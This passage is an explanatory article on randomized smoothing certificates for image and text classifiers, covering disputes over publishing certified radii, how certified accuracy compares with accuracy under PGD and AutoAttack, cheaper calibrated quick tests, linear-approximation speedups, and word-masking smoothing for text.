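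Cullen and colleagues also argue that publishing certificates can help an attacker. Someone who knows that an image has a certified radius of 0.8 can start searching more than 0.8 away from it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that companies will drop other protections because they see the word "guarantee", although certificates of this kind do not cover rotations, theft of the model or backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training).

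The first objection stands if the user knows of no limit on the attack's size. But an attack known to be smaller than the radius around the received image cannot have changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point out that the answer may still be wrong. Tests on labelled images can estimate how often that happens, but cannot identify which answers are wrong.

Publishing radii saves time only for attackers willing to make changes larger than the radius. It cannot help an attacker who must stay within the radius, because there is no successful attack to find there.

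Certified accuracy usually understates how well a classifier withstands known attacks, partly because the proof assumes a worst-case decision boundary and partly because the certificate is estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. Testing with attacks, by contrast, overstates robustness. At 8/255, the fast-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 51.3% against 50-step PGD but 42.4% against AutoAttack, so a researcher who had used PGD alone would have overestimated its robustness by at least 8.9 points.

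Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack also often refer to different sets of changes. The earlier estimates of certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were about 68% to 70%, compared with 76% for the adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. But the certificates at that level cover every change with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.435, including large changes to a few pixels, which an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 cannot make. Errors in the statistics can also make a certified radius too large. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* points out that some earlier procedures for the full radius formula divided the permitted risk of error incorrectly among the classes, and gives a counterexample.

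### What cheaper certificates give up

In the 2026 test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 56% of ImageNet images correctly at radius 0.14. It used 2,000 passes through the network per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. For comparison, they list a network with limits built into its layers that needs one pass and has a certified accuracy of 35%.

Many images need fewer copies at such a small radius. At σ = 0.5, the correct class needs only 61% of the votes for a radius of 0.14, and 14 unanimous copies are enough to establish that with 99.9% confidence. Lin and colleagues mention earlier methods that adjust the number of copies to the image. These methods keep the usual guarantee if the statistical calculation accounts for the stopping rule, but images with close votes still need many copies.

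Zargarbashi and colleagues save more by replacing the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's highest class probability exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect calibration images from the same source as the future inputs. They need no labels.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each one.
3. Count a false approval whenever the quick test accepts an image that the full certificate rejects.
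4. Raise the threshold until false approvals are rare enough to stay below a chosen rate, such as 5%, even when an attacker alters the inputs.

Step 4 allows for attacks by applying the smoothing theorem to the rate of false approvals instead of a class's votes. To keep that rate within 5% under attacks of radius up to 0.14 at σ = 0.5, it must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28) = 2.7% on noisy images that haven't been attacked. In the version that tests one noisy copy of each calibration image, this permits up to 26 false approvals among 1,000 images.

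On ImageNet, the quick test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. It used one pass per image, or 51 including the passes that chose the label. A second version ran the full certificate whenever the quick test rejected an image. It approved 72% of images and used 829 passes on average. The extra two percentage points over full smoothing are images that the quick test approved but the full certificate would have rejected.

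The saving changes what the user can rely on, because the 5% limit is an average over many inputs and possible calibration sets, not a guarantee for any particular image or class. If the test approves 56% of inputs, as many as one approval in eleven could be false, and all the false approvals could be photographs of the same kind of object. The limit also doesn't hold if future images come from a different source.

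Lin and colleagues avoid most passes in another way. They approximate the network near the image by a linear function, calculate how its class scores would vary under noise, and sample from that distribution. They report certification up to 494 times as fast as standard smoothing on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. Their statistical bound allows for chance in the final sampling, but its formulas do not include the error of the linear approximation. That error could be large, since a linear approximation is accurate for small changes and the noise vectors on CIFAR-10 have a length of 13.9 at σ = 0.25. The method is meant to work without noise training, but the votes of a clean-trained network are usually poor, so the certificate may describe a vote that the real network would not produce.

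### Smoothing for text

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, because there are no intermediate values between, say, "not" and "very". One alternative is to hide each word independently with some probability, such as 0.8. If an attacker replaces k words, the noise hides all of them with probability 0.8^k, and the classifier then sees the same text as it would have without the attack. No class's vote share can therefore change by more than 1 − 0.8^k. For one replaced word that is 20 percentage points, so any answer with more than 70% of the votes is safe. For three replaced words an answer needs more than 98.8%, and for four this argument certifies nothing. The guarantee depends on the number of words replaced, regardless of how much the replacements change the meaning.

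The ideal classifier now picks the most probable class given the words that remain visible, averaging over all the texts that could have contained them. Suppose 70% of reviews read "very good" and are positive, and 30% read "not good" and are negative. Whenever the noise hides the first word, the best answer is "positive". For "not good", only the 20% of votes cast with the first word visible are therefore "negative", and the smoothed classifier gets every negative review wrong. For "very good", the vote for "positive" is unanimous, which certifies the answer against one replaced word. That certificate is valid, even though it covers the change from "very" to "not", which reverses the correct label.

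If the attacker can add or remove words, the direction of the change also matters. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that a user who receives a text with inserted words has to certify against deletions, because deleting those words restores the original. They expect quick tests to make certificates practical for language models, where thousands of passes per input would take especially heavy computation. The guarantee from a quick test calibrated on film reviews would still hold only on average, and only for inputs like those reviews.
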